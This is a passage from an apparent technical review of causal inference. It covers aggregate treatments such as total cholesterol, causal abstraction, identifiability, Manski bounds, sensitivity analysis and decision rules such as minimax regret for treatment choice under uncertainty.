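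That seems a little too strong when the policy works much like the instrument. If the instrument was the price of restaurant meals and the policy is a tax on them, both might change diets in similar ways. But a government considering such a tax could study how prices affect body mass index without estimating the effect of a calorie.

Partial versions of the two conditions can also be enough. With two components and equal weights, the paper's general formula for the error reduces to

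effect − estimate = (β₁ − β₂)(d₁ − s₁)

where s₁ is component 1's share of the change that the instrument produces. For the cholesterol example this is 3 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −1.8, the difference between −0.4 and +1.4. The error is small if the components have similar effects or if the policy and the instrument move them in similar proportions. A researcher who can put limits on both differences can therefore limit the error without measuring the components.

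The problem comes from aggregating the treatment. Tsao and colleagues find that aggregating the instrument or outcome causes no trouble for this method as long as the treatment is not an aggregate.

### Can the data reveal the problem?

An instrument must affect the outcome only through the treatment. This condition usually fails when the treatment is an aggregate, even if the instrument affects the outcome only through the aggregate's components. For example, two patients with the same total cholesterol but different versions of the gene used as the instrument will tend to have different mixtures of LDL and HDL, and so different risks.

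Tsao and colleagues prove that in a linear model with normally distributed noise, the data look the same as if the instrument had a direct effect on the outcome. Existing corrections for direct effects don't generally solve the problem, because the correct answer depends on the policy and the instrument data contain no information about the policy.

A researcher with several instruments can compare their estimates. A second gene that moved LDL by 0.2 and HDL by 0.8 would give −0.4 instead of +1.4, and the disagreement would show that something was wrong. The Sargan test is a formal version of this comparison. In simulations with 1,000 cases each, it worked well when both instruments were strongly correlated with the treatment. When one was weak, the test rarely detected the problem at a false-alarm rate of 1% and did somewhat better at 50%. When both were weak, it was practically useless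 at either rate. Tsao and colleagues recommend using strong instruments and accepting many false alarms.

Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence, because two genes that both moved LDL by 0.8 and HDL by 0.2 would give the same estimate of +1.4, and the drug would still do harm.

The same idea applies beyond instruments. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, recommend checking whether a model of an outcome still holds in new environments that leave the causal mechanisms intact. If it doesn't, either its variables aren't causes of the outcome or they describe the system at the wrong level of detail. The conflicting diet experiments would have been such a warning. But a failed check doesn't show which explanation is right, and a model with badly chosen variables can still pass if every environment happens to change the components in the same proportions.

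Tsao and colleagues use algebra and simulated data to show that the error has no upper limit in principle, but they don't measure how large it is in published studies of education or diet. Their model is also linear. In a nonlinear model, the effect of an aggregate would usually depend on its starting level too, and even more on how someone changes the components. But nonlinear relationships can sometimes help researchers identify the components and then estimate a separate effect for each.

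### Moving between fine and coarse models

Measuring LDL and HDL separately solves the problem in the example, but the finest available description isn't always practical. Engineers can't track each of the roughly 10²² molecules in a liter of gas, but they can predict its behavior well from temperature and pressure, which are also aggregates. Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model can stand in for a finer one.

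Rubenstein and colleagues give a precise condition. Let τ be the function that computes the coarse variables from the fine ones, such as the sum of LDL and HDL. Let ω match each allowed intervention i in the fine model with an intervention in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every allowed i,

τ(P_fine under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i))

Intervening in the fine model and then computing the coarse variables must give the same probabilities as intervening in the coarse model directly. The two diets break this condition because both correspond to the same intervention on total cholesterol but lead to different risks of heart disease, and a coarse model can predict only one risk for that intervention.

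The matching must also preserve the order in which interventions build on each other. Suppose someone can remove one light bulb from a room and then a second. In the coarse model, it must be possible to carry out the counterpart of removing both bulbs after the counterpart of removing the first. Otherwise, the second step could contradict the first in the coarse model.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in linear models, one can replace a set of causes with their average, and a set of outcomes with theirs, if every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. With a single outcome, this is proportional aggregation with equal weights.

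Whether the condition holds depends on which interventions are allowed. A clinic that prescribes only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL could use total cholesterol with little error. If the clinic added a diet that acts mainly on HDL, the same model could become misleading, even though the human body would work as it did before.

Exact transformations are rare, so several researchers have proposed ways to measure how far a coarse model departs from a finer one. Beckers and co-authors base the measure on a chosen distance between outcomes, which lets users give more weight to the outcomes that matter. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object that users must then decide how important the coarse variables are before they know whether those variables are any good. They also point out that if the task is known, users can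 judge the coarse model by the actions it recommends. This seems the better test for a decision-maker, because a model that slightly misjudges every diet's effect can still pick the best diet, but it can also rank two similar diets in the wrong order.

Rischel and Weichwald worry mainly that small errors can grow when someone simplifies a model in several steps. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. They remove the influence of one air conditioner from the model, then that of the other. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the error is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. The error for the two steps together is 1.52, more than twice the sum of the separate errors. The original model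 gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value on the scale, but in the final model this almost never happens.

This cannot happen with their own measure, because the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors of the steps. For the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37.

To use their framework, the modeler must state how each coarse intervention is carried out in the fine model, if necessary by assigning probabilities to different methods. Even a thermometer reading can be set in different ways, such as holding a lighter next to the thermometer or taping its needle in place, and neither would warm the room. For cholesterol, the modeler would have to list the diets and how each one affects LDL and HDL. A wider range of diets leads to a larger error, so the measure reflects how much error a vague instruction introduces.

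### Causes that depend on the available actions

A hospital could avoid the problem by treating the diets as the actions and not asking what effect total cholesterol has. According to Dawid, a decision-maker needs nothing more. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, compare this to studying a machine only by turning its outside knobs. They consider it clean but "cheap", because it gives up on understanding what happens inside. A hospital that had tested three diets would have no basis for predicting the effect of a fourth.

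They argue that for coarse variables, even the direction of causation can depend on which actions are available. In their toy model, X₁ determines Y₁, and Y₂ determines X₂. An observer sees only the average of the two X variables and the average of the two Y variables. Someone who can change X₁ and Y₁ finds that average X influences average Y, because raising X₁ by 2 raises both averages by 1, while raising Y₁ doesn't change average X. Someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ finds the reverse. Both are right about their own actions, and no further fact determines which average causes the other.

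Another of their examples is closer to a decision an algorithm might make. A city can reduce traffic on a road by imposing a low speed limit or by offering more public transport. The speed limit may send drivers onto other roads, but public transport would not. A program that estimates "the effect of less traffic on this road" leaves out how the traffic is reduced, which the city needs to know.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose defining causal direction from a set of elementary actions. X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or changes that relation and leaves X alone. In their example, a child places a ball on a sloping track, and a sensor measures its speed further along. An older child may start the ball higher up, which changes the starting position but not how speed depends on it. Moving the sensor changes how speed depends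 on position but not where the child puts the ball, so position causes speed. Changing the speeds while preserving the reverse relation, from speed to position, would take two carefully coordinated actions.

The definition can give strange results. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls, and the elementary actions are exchanging a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and adding or removing a red ball. An exchange changes the number of blue balls but not the total, while adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the exchange were a chemical reaction that turned red molecules into blue ones, the amount of product would count as a cause of the amount of raw material. Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this dependence on the other available actions may be worrying,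 but they see no way around it when inspecting the system doesn't settle the causal direction. Under their proposal, someone also has to decide which actions are elementary.

### What makes a learned representation causal?

Many machine-learning systems receive raw data such as image pixels, which are poor causal variables. Causal representation learning tries to learn better ones from the data. A designer then has to judge whether the learned variables are causal, but Jørgensen and colleagues argue that that question has no answer until someone specifies which real actions count as interventions on those variables.

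In one illustrative dialogue, a researcher claims that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. A colleague does something that sets B to 5, but A changes as well. The first researcher replies that the colleague must have intervened on A too. If the researchers accept an action as the right intervention only when the result matches the prediction, no experiment can prove the model wrong.

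Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity follows from four requirements that all seem reasonable:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeler considers.
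- An action that creates dependencies which the causal graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

If a rule for matching actions to interventions meets all four requirements, it is circular for every action that changes the distribution of the variables. Making a model testable therefore requires giving up at least one requirement. For example, one could insist that every intervention makes the variable it sets independent of its causes, even if another kind of intervention would explain the results better.

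Under that rule, an experiment can refute the total-cholesterol model. In the paper's example, LDL and HDL vary independently and by similar amounts in the population, so an extra unit of total cholesterol goes with an extra 0.5 on the heart-disease score. An action that raises LDL by 1 also raises the total by 1, but it adds 2 to the score instead of the predicted 0.5. The researcher can see this from the total and the score alone, without knowing that LDL and HDL exist. Under the circular rule, the same experiment can't refute the model, because only actions that raise LDL and HDL equally count as interventions on the total. A model in which heart disease causes total cholesterol fails too. The paper shows that, with a non-circular rule and interventions on both variables, no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease makes correct predictions.

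Whether a representation is causal depends on a chosen set of interventions and a rule for matching actions to them. It is causal if some causal model of its variables correctly predicts the result of every action that the rule matches to an intervention in the set. A system can therefore have several causal representations at different levels of detail. A representation that always has the same value also meets this definition but is useless, so a designer needs further criteria, such as keeping most of the information in the data or helping with a particular task.

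Whether a simple variable is acceptable can depend on the rule for setting its value. Suppose an agent can move to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions give a reward of +1 and one gives −1, while two of the right positions give −1 and one gives +1. A model with only the variable "left or right" predicts a two-thirds chance of +1 on the left. This is correct if "go left" means choosing evenly among the three left positions. It is wrong if "go left" means taking the shortest route to the left side, because the agent then always ends up at the position that gives −1. Making a language model more honest is ambiguous in the same way, because researchers can use different training methods, which may also change other things about the model.

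Much of the theory in this field concerns identifiability, meaning that a method can recover the underlying variables from data, apart from their order and scale. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this is not enough for correct predictions. In one example, A influences B, and a learning method has data from ordinary conditions and two experiments, one on each variable. Under the assumptions of an existing theorem, the method can recover both variables and the arrow between them. Raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5, and the recovered model predicts this correctly. But a third action, absent from the data, raises both A and B by 1. Under the non-circular rules they consider, this action counts as an intervention on A, so the model's prediction for B is wrong. To guarantee correct predictions, the designer needs assumptions about every action someone might take later, as well as about the experiments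 in the training data.

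## When can data not reveal the effect of an action?

Even with well-chosen variables and unlimited records, an algorithm may be unable to learn what an action would do, because two models of the world can produce exactly the same records but predict different effects for that action.

### Two models with the same data

Two causal models can produce the same data but predict different effects of an action. In the first model, X is a fair coin and Y copies it. In the second, a hidden fair coin U sets both X and Y, and X has no influence on Y. In both models, X and Y are both 1 half the time and both 0 the other half. But if someone sets X to 1, the probability that Y is 1, written P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), is 1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. Collecting more records would not show which model is right. Knowing that X came before Y wouldn't help either, since that can be true in both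 models.

An effect is identifiable when this cannot happen. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, define it by comparing every pair of models, M₁ and M₂, that share a causal graph. The effect of X on Y is identifiable from the graph if, for every such pair,

P₁(v) = P₂(v) > 0 for all v implies P₁(y | do(x)) = P₂(y | do(x))

where v stands for any combination of values of the recorded variables. Both coin models fit the same graph, which has arrows from U to X, from U to Y and from X to Y, because an arrow in this theory allows an influence without requiring one. The condition "> 0" means that every combination must sometimes occur. The coins break it, since X = 1 never occurs with Y = 0. If Y comes out the wrong way 1% of the time in both models, the condition holds, and the answers are 0.99 and 0.5.

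According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all causal models, as in the example, observational data leave some effects of interventions undetermined. Something besides the data has to rule out the rival models.

### Randomizing and adjusting

The simplest remedy is to randomize. If an experimenter sets X by tossing a separate coin, the observed P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)), so the two models predict different data.

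If nobody can run an experiment, measuring the confounders may be enough. The calculation that reversed the kidney-stone result is an example of the back-door formula,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

where the sum runs over the values of the measured variables z. It works because the intervention leaves z as it was, and because people with the same z are comparable whichever action they received. In terms of the graph, z must block every "back-door" path, meaning a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X, and must not include anything that X influences. Recording U would satisfy this for the coins but still wouldn't give an answer in the second model. There X always equals U, so nobody ever sees what happens when X is 1 and U is 0.

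Adjusting for a variable recorded before the action can make the estimated effect less accurate, though some statisticians have recommended adjusting for all such variables. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives two examples from Pearl and simulates each with a million cases in which the true effect is zero. In the first, the recorded variable has two hidden causes, one of which also influences the treatment and the other the outcome. The unadjusted estimate is correctly 0. Adjusting gives −0.2, because among cases with the same recorded value, a high level of one hidden cause tends to go with a low level of the other. In the second, the recorded variable influences only the treatment, and a hidden confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome. Adjusting raises the error from 0.33 to 0.50, because it removes variation in the treatment that doesn't come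 from the confounder, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of what remains.

The data can't confirm that the chosen variables are enough, but they can cast doubt on it. Studies of elderly people had found that flu vaccination greatly reduced hospital admissions and deaths. A 2006 study by Jackson and colleagues, described in the textbook, looked at the weeks before the flu season, when the vaccine could do little. The apparent benefit was even larger then, which suggests that the vaccinated people differed from the others in some unrecorded way.

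### Going through the front door

An effect is sometimes identifiable even when a confounder is hidden. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only through smoking. In this invented population, half the people smoke, and 90% of smokers but only 10% of nonsmokers have tar deposits. The table shows how many get cancer.

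| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 31% | 21% |
| Nonsmokers | 19% | 9% |

Overall, 30% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers get cancer, a difference of 20 points. An analyst who has never heard of the gene can find out how much of this smoking causes:

1. The gene doesn't confound the effect of smoking on tar, so smoking raises the chance of tar from 10% to 90%.
2. The gene does confound tar and cancer, but only through smoking, so the analyst can adjust for smoking. With tar, the risk is 0.5 × 31 + 0.5 × 19 = 25%. Without it, the risk is 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 9 = 15%.
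3. If everyone smoked, the risk would be 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 15 = 24%. If nobody did, it would be 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 15 = 16%.

Smoking therefore adds 8 points, and the gene accounts for the other 12. With m for the variable in the middle, the general front-door formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) · Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′)

The result depends on the arrows missing from the graph. If smoking also harmed the lungs without leaving tar, or if the gene made lungs retain more tar, the 8-point figure would be wrong.

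### What the completeness theorems establish

Both formulas follow from the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(). Each applies when the graph meets a stated condition:

- Drop an observation that carries no further information about the outcome.
- Replace an intervention with an observation when both would have the same implications for the outcome.
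- Drop an intervention that has no influence on the outcome.

To calculate an effect from ordinary records, an analyst tries to rewrite it as an expression without do(). An analyst who can't find such an expression may have missed one, but the completeness theorems show when none exists. Shpitser and Pearl's 2006 ID algorithm takes a graph and an effect and returns either a formula or a failure, and they proved that a failure means the effect is not identifiable from that graph. Huang and Valtorta independently proved the same for their own algorithm, and both pairs showed that the three rules of do-calculus can derive a formula for every identifiable effect. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) extended the result to effects within groups defined by an observed characteristic.

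The algorithms start by grouping recorded variables that share hidden causes. In the smoking example, smoking and cancer form one group and tar is on its own. Tar's part of the answer is P(m | x). For cancer's part, the algorithm can average over smoking, because smoking has no direct arrow to cancer. This average is the inner sum of the front-door formula. In the two-coin example, X and Y form one group and X has a direct arrow to Y, so the algorithm can't average over X and stops. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) calls the pattern that causes failure a "hedge", and the coin graph is the simplest case.

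These theorems assume that the graph is correct and has no cycles, that the analyst knows the exact joint distribution of the recorded variables, and that every combination of their values has a nonzero probability. They don't assume that the relationships between variables have any particular shape. If the graph has no hidden confounders, every effect is identifiable. The usual proofs assume that each hidden variable has no causes and exactly two recorded effects, but analysts can convert other graphs to this form without changing which effects are identifiable.

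Even when the ID algorithm fails, data may therefore still reveal the effect under assumptions that a graph can't express. The algorithm would reject the graph in the cholesterol example, where the instrumental variable method gives a single number only because the model is linear. Ibeling and Icard (2021) mention in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that observational data reveal the whole model, including the direction of the arrows, if there are no hidden confounders, all relationships are linear and the noise doesn't follow a normal distribution.

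The rules can also fail to derive an answer that the data determine when the data are split across tables. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) constructs a case with four recorded variables and three tables that each cover two of the variables. Together with the graph, the tables determine the joint distribution of another pair, but no sequence of the rules can derive it. An organization that combines separate registers could face this problem. Kivva and colleagues confirm that the rules are complete for a single dataset covering all the recorded variables, meaning that they can derive every effect that the data and graph determine.

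### Bounds without assumptions

When an effect is not identifiable, the records still rule out some values. The economist Charles Manski worked out which ones in 1990, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the derivation for a yes-or-no action and outcome. Write Y₁ for the outcome a person would have with X = 1. Then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1, X = 1) + P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0) · P(X = 0)

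The records show everything here except P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0), the chance of a good outcome if people who did not get the action had got it. That is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and

P(Y = 1, X = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) ≤ P(Y = 1, X = 1) + P(X = 0)

For the two coins, the lower bound is 0.5 and the upper bound is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The two models give these values, and each value in between comes from some other model that produces the same records.

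The bounds for do(X = 0) work the same way and have width P(X = 1). To get the lowest possible effect, subtract the upper bound for do(X = 0) from the lower bound for do(X = 1), and do the reverse for the highest. The total width is

P(X = 0) + P(X = 1) = 1

whatever the data show. Before seeing any data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records always remove exactly half of that range. After simplifying, the bounds are

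−P(X ≠ Y) ≤ effect ≤ P(X = Y)

Without further assumptions, the bounds on the average effect of a yes-or-no action always include zero, so records can't prove that the action helps or harms on average.

The kidney-stone records don't show how each patient would have fared under the other surgery. Open surgery could have been the better choice only for the 273 patients who had it and recovered and the 61 for whom keyhole surgery failed, or 334 of 700. It could have been the worse choice only for the other 366. So the effect of open surgery over keyhole surgery on the success rate lies between −52 and +48 percentage points. In 1953, the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers, but gave them up because they were so wide.

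Bounds become more useful when combined with modest assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) advises researchers to add assumptions one at a time and report how much each narrows the range, so readers can see which assumption produces the conclusion. For example, if a treatment never harms anyone, the lower bound on its effect rises to zero while the upper bound stays the same.

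An instrument can narrow the range of possible effects without a linear model. Suppose that in a drug trial 80% of the people assigned the drug take it, and 30% of the others obtain it anyway. Assignment is random and affects health only through the drug, so the success rate if everyone took the drug must satisfy Manski's bounds in both groups. Those bounds have width 0.2 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, so the rate lies in a range no wider than 0.2. For the success rate if nobody took the drug, the widths are 0.8 and 0.3, so the range is no wider than 0.3. The range for the effect is therefore no wider than 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, half the width without the instrument.

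### Limiting the hidden confounding

Data can give a single number for an action's effect if we assume there is no hidden confounding, but without any assumptions they give only a range that always includes zero. Sensitivity analysis covers the cases between these two extremes by calculating how strong the hidden confounding would have to be to change the conclusion.

It began with the dispute over smoking. In 1959 Cornfield and colleagues answered Fisher by showing that a hidden cause would need an implausibly strong link with smoking to explain the association with lung cancer. A modern version of their argument is the E-value. If one group has R times the risk of another, the E-value is

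E = R + √(R(R − 1))

A confounder can fully explain the difference in risk only if it is at least E times as common in the higher-risk group as in the other, or if it multiplies the risk of disease by at least E. E is about 19.5 for a risk ratio of 10 but only 1.9 for a risk ratio of 1.3, so a much weaker confounder could explain the smaller difference.

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits how much the hidden variables can influence who gets the action. Let e(x) be the chance of the action for people with recorded characteristics x, and e₀(x, u) the chance for those who also have hidden characteristics u. The model assumes that

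1/Λ ≤ [e₀(x, u) / (1 − e₀(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

so knowing u changes the odds of getting the action by a factor of at most Λ. If half of similar patients have open surgery and Λ is 2, knowing how frail a patient is could move that chance to anywhere between one third and two thirds. Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and the range widens towards Manski's bounds as Λ grows.

The limit on odds also restricts the unseen outcomes, because no hidden type of patient can be more than Λ times as common in one treatment group as in the other. Open surgery failed in 27% of the large-stone patients who had it. If Λ is 2, it would have failed in between 13.5% and 54% of the large-stone patients who had keyhole surgery. Manski's bounds allow anything from 0% to 100%. If we treat the recorded rates as exact, repeating this calculation for both operations and both stone sizes gives the following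 ranges for the advantage of open surgery.

| Λ | Effect of open over keyhole surgery (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 to 9.0 |
| 1.5 | −2.0 to 14.0 |
| 2 | −7.1 to 21.6 |
| No limit | −52.3 to 47.7 |

The range includes zero once Λ reaches about 1.34. To judge whether that is a large value, a researcher can leave out each recorded variable in turn and see how much it changes the odds of treatment. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach from Hsu and Small. Stone size is the only recorded variable here, and it changes the odds of open surgery by a factor of more than 3. An unrecorded factor could therefore influence the surgeons much less than stone size did and still cancel the advantage of open surgery, so the case for open surgery is weaker than it appears from the reweighted figures alone.

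However, the model may be too pessimistic, since it puts no limit on how strongly the hidden factor affects success. In its worst case, surgeons chose patients almost as if they knew how each operation would turn out. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) reports a related criticism, that a single unusual kind of patient can determine Λ for everyone. The paper instead limits the hidden factor's average influence.

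Jin and colleagues choose Λ differently for a job-training program in which officials had randomly assigned eligibility. They use eligibility as an instrument to obtain separate bounds, then take the smallest Λ whose lower bound is no higher than the one from the instrument. Most datasets have no such benchmark, so researchers usually have to choose Λ by judgment. That choice can matter a lot. In the second two-coin model, the hidden coin completely determines X, so any finite Λ rules that model out by assumption and leaves an effect of exactly 1.

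A careless calculation can also make the range too wide. Dorn and Guo (2021) show in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that an earlier method allows for hidden confounders that the data rule out. In their example, half of the people at every value of a recorded variable get treatment, but the earlier method still includes cases where treatment goes to one third of the people with values below zero and two thirds of those with values above zero. With Λ = 2, the average outcome under treatment lies within 0.27 of zero, but the earlier method can give a range many times wider if the recorded variable varies a lot. A researcher using that method might wrongly conclude that a small amount of confounding could overturn the result.

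### More records or an experiment?

An algorithm may lack a reliable estimate of an action's effect because there is hidden confounding, there are too few records, or some group never received the action, and these problems have different remedies.

| Problem | Example | More records of the same kind | Randomized experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounding | Surgeons judged frailty by eye | no help | removes it |
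| Small sample | Only 80 large-stone patients had keyhole surgery | solves it | helps only if large enough |
| Group never treated | No patient over 80 had open surgery | no help | helps if it includes the group |

With 100 times as many kidney-stone patients and the same success rates, the 95% interval around the 5.4-point estimate would shrink from about [−1, 12] to about [4.7, 6.0], but any bias from frailty would remain. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for bounds, where a confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows but the range left by a lack of identification does not narrow even when the whole distribution is known.

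Kern and colleagues place people who never receive a treatment under estimatability, together with a shortage of data. That classification fits only groups who are sometimes treated, however rarely, because enough records will eventually include some treated members. If the surgeons' rule excludes everyone over 80 from open surgery, a million more records will still include no open surgery on anyone over 80.

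This problem affects only the missing group. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) applies Manski's reasoning to that group alone by filling in the lowest and then the highest possible outcome. If patients over 80 make up 10% of the total and there is no other problem, the possible success rates for giving everyone open surgery span 10 percentage points. The analyst can narrow this range by assuming that success changes smoothly with age, so that patients aged 79 provide some information about patients aged 81.

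An experiment can include people whom earlier policies left out, if doctors and ethics committees allow it. If some participants don't follow their assignment, any comparison of those who took the treatment with those who didn't is confounded again. The assignment can still serve as an instrument, as in the drug trial above.

Even a perfect experiment may not show whether an action affects individual people. In an example from Ibeling and Icard, a hidden coin flip determines how each person responds. Half the people have a good outcome only with the action, and the other half only without it. An experiment finds good outcomes half the time with or without the action, so the average effect is zero, although the action helps half the people and harms the rest. The results would be the same if the action affected no one. Ibeling and Icard prove that any assumption strong enough to settle such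 questions in general from experimental data is impossible to verify statistically. A researcher who suspects that people respond in opposite ways has to find a measurable characteristic that separates them, and then compare the effects in the two groups.

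## How should an algorithm choose when effects are known only within bounds?

Suppose a hospital's present treatment succeeds for 50% of patients, and a new one would succeed for somewhere between 40% and 80%. Switching could lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points or raise it by up to 30, and more records of the same kind won't narrow that range. The patients need treatment now, so the hospital can't wait for an experiment. It also can't simply maximize expected utility, because it has no probabilities for the effects within the range. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but the rules give different answers in this example.

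### Four rules for one choice

A Bayesian decision-maker chooses a prior, a probability distribution over the possible effects, and takes the action with the best average result under that prior. If every effect between −0.1 and +0.3 is equally likely, the average effect is +0.1, so everyone should get the new treatment.

An algorithm using maximin picks the option whose worst possible result is best. If a new treatment might succeed for as few as 40% of patients, while the present one succeeds for 50%, the algorithm would give everyone the present one.

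Minimax regret picks the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Suppose the hospital gives the new treatment to a randomly chosen share a of its patients. If the effect is +0.3, the hospital should have switched everyone, and its regret is 0.3(1 − a). If the effect is −0.1, it should have switched nobody, and its regret is 0.1a. Effects in between cause less regret than one of these extremes. As a rises, the first regret falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

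0.3(1 − a) = 0.1a, so a = 0.75

Switching 75% of patients limits the worst regret to 0.075, compared with 0.1 for switching everyone and 0.3 for switching nobody. With 1,000 patients, the hospital would switch 750. It would gain 225 successes instead of a possible 300 if the effect is +0.3, and lose 75 if the effect is −0.1. Either way, it ends up 75 successes short of the best choice. For any lower bound L below zero and upper bound U above zero, the share to switch that minimizes the worst regret is U / (U − L). Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, credit this result to Manski and note that it is the only minimax-regret answer when the bounds are known exactly.

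The fourth rule keeps the current practice unless a change is certain to help. The bounds on the effect include zero, so the hospital keeps its current treatment.

| Rule | Share switched | Change if effect is −0.1 (points) | Change if effect is +0.3 (points) | Worst regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average, all effects equally likely | 100% | −10 | +30 | 10 |
| Maximin | 0% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
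| Minimax regret | 75% | −7.5 | +22.5 | 7.5 |
| Keep the present practice | 0% | 0 | 0 | 30 |

### What the rules assume

The Bayesian answer depends on the prior. If a doctor believes that only the two extreme effects are possible, the hospital should switch when the doctor puts the chance of +0.3 above 25%. Enough data would normally correct a bad prior, but these records determine only the bounds, not where the effect lies between them, so two doctors with the same unlimited records could still disagree. A prior does let a doctor use other knowledge, for example that similar drugs have rarely done harm. Under the other three rules, such knowledge affects the choice only if it narrows the bounds.

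Maximin doesn't account for how much the hospital could gain, so a hospital following it would reject the new treatment even if the range were −0.001 to +0.5. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in a broad class of problems, a policymaker who follows maximin can do no better than ignore all the data and keep the status quo. The rule makes more sense when a result below some minimum would be disastrous.

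The maximin choice also depends on which success rate is uncertain. Suppose the present treatment succeeds for 35–55% of patients and the new one for 45–65%. The effect still lies between −0.1 and +0.3, but under maximin everyone now switches to the new treatment, because its lowest possible success rate is 45%, compared with 35% for the present one.

Keeping the present practice protects patients from a change that would make things worse on average. But if the hospital already used the new treatment, it would keep that treatment based on the same evidence. And because Manski's bounds always include zero, a hospital relying on them would never change treatments.

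One argument for the rule is that the results of the present practice have been recorded. Jin and colleagues apply the rule to programs that people now join by choice. In one version, officials make a program compulsory for a group only if the people who now decline it would gain even in the worst case. They bar a group from the program only if the people who now join would lose even in the best case. Otherwise, they let people choose.

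The kidney-stone records show how the rules respond differently as uncertainty grows. Suppose a hospital uses keyhole surgery and cares only about clearing stones. If hidden factors change the odds of treatment by a factor of at most 1.2, open surgery is better by 2 to 9 percentage points, and the hospital should switch. If the limit is 1.5, open surgery's advantage is between −2 and 14 points. The rule of keeping the present practice then gives no patients open surgery, whereas minimax regret gives it to 88% of them. That share falls to 75% with a limit of 2 and to 48% with no limit.

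### Regret depends on the menu

The main theoretical objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between two others, even if nobody chooses the new option. Hruza and colleagues extend the rule to several treatments, calculating each treatment's worst-case loss as the highest possible result among the alternatives minus its own lowest possible result.

If every patient must get the same treatment, the worst-case loss is 80 − 50 = 30 points for the hospital's present treatment and 50 − 40 = 10 points for the new one, so the hospital chooses the new one. If an untested third treatment that might succeed for anywhere from 20% to 90% of patients is added, the worst-case losses become 40 points for the present treatment, 50 for the new one and 60 for the third. The hospital then goes back to the present treatment, although it has learned nothing more about the first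 two.

Bayesian averages and maximin don't have this problem, since they score each option separately. A defender of minimax regret could reply that adding a third treatment changes what the hospital might miss. But the algorithm's designer then has to decide which alternatives count as available, and that decision can determine the result.

### Should a hospital randomize treatment?

Minimax regret also requires the hospital to treat identical patients differently, which patients and doctors may find unfair. Montiel Olea and colleagues expect policymakers to be reluctant to apply a new policy to only part of a population, although researchers routinely do so in experiments.

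If the hospital can't randomize, it should switch everyone to the new treatment when the midpoint of the bounds is above zero. The midpoint here is +0.1, so it should switch everyone, although the worst-case regret is 0.1 without randomization, up from 0.075 with it. A Bayesian who considers all effects in the range equally likely would make the same choice.

Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, apply the midpoint rule to the chance that treatment makes a person better off. Even a randomized trial usually gives only bounds on this chance, because it can't show individual effects. If treating someone in vain is as bad as helping someone is good, the midpoint must be above 50% to favor treatment. If treating in vain is twice as bad, the midpoint must be above two thirds. Bounds of 40% and 80% have a midpoint of 60%, so the rule favors treatment in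 the first case but not the second.

The hospital can spread its risk by drawing lots for each patient instead of tossing one weighted coin for everyone. A single toss with a 75% chance of switching all the patients has the same expected regret, but it leaves a 25% chance that nobody switches, in which case the hospital could miss the full 30 points.

Randomizing also creates an experiment. With 750 patients on the new treatment and 250 on the old one, the hospital could estimate the effect with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish an effect of −10 points from one of +30. It could then choose one treatment for later patients. The calculation that gives 75% leaves out this benefit, so it understates the case for randomizing when the hospital will face the same decision again.

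### Learning a policy against the worst model

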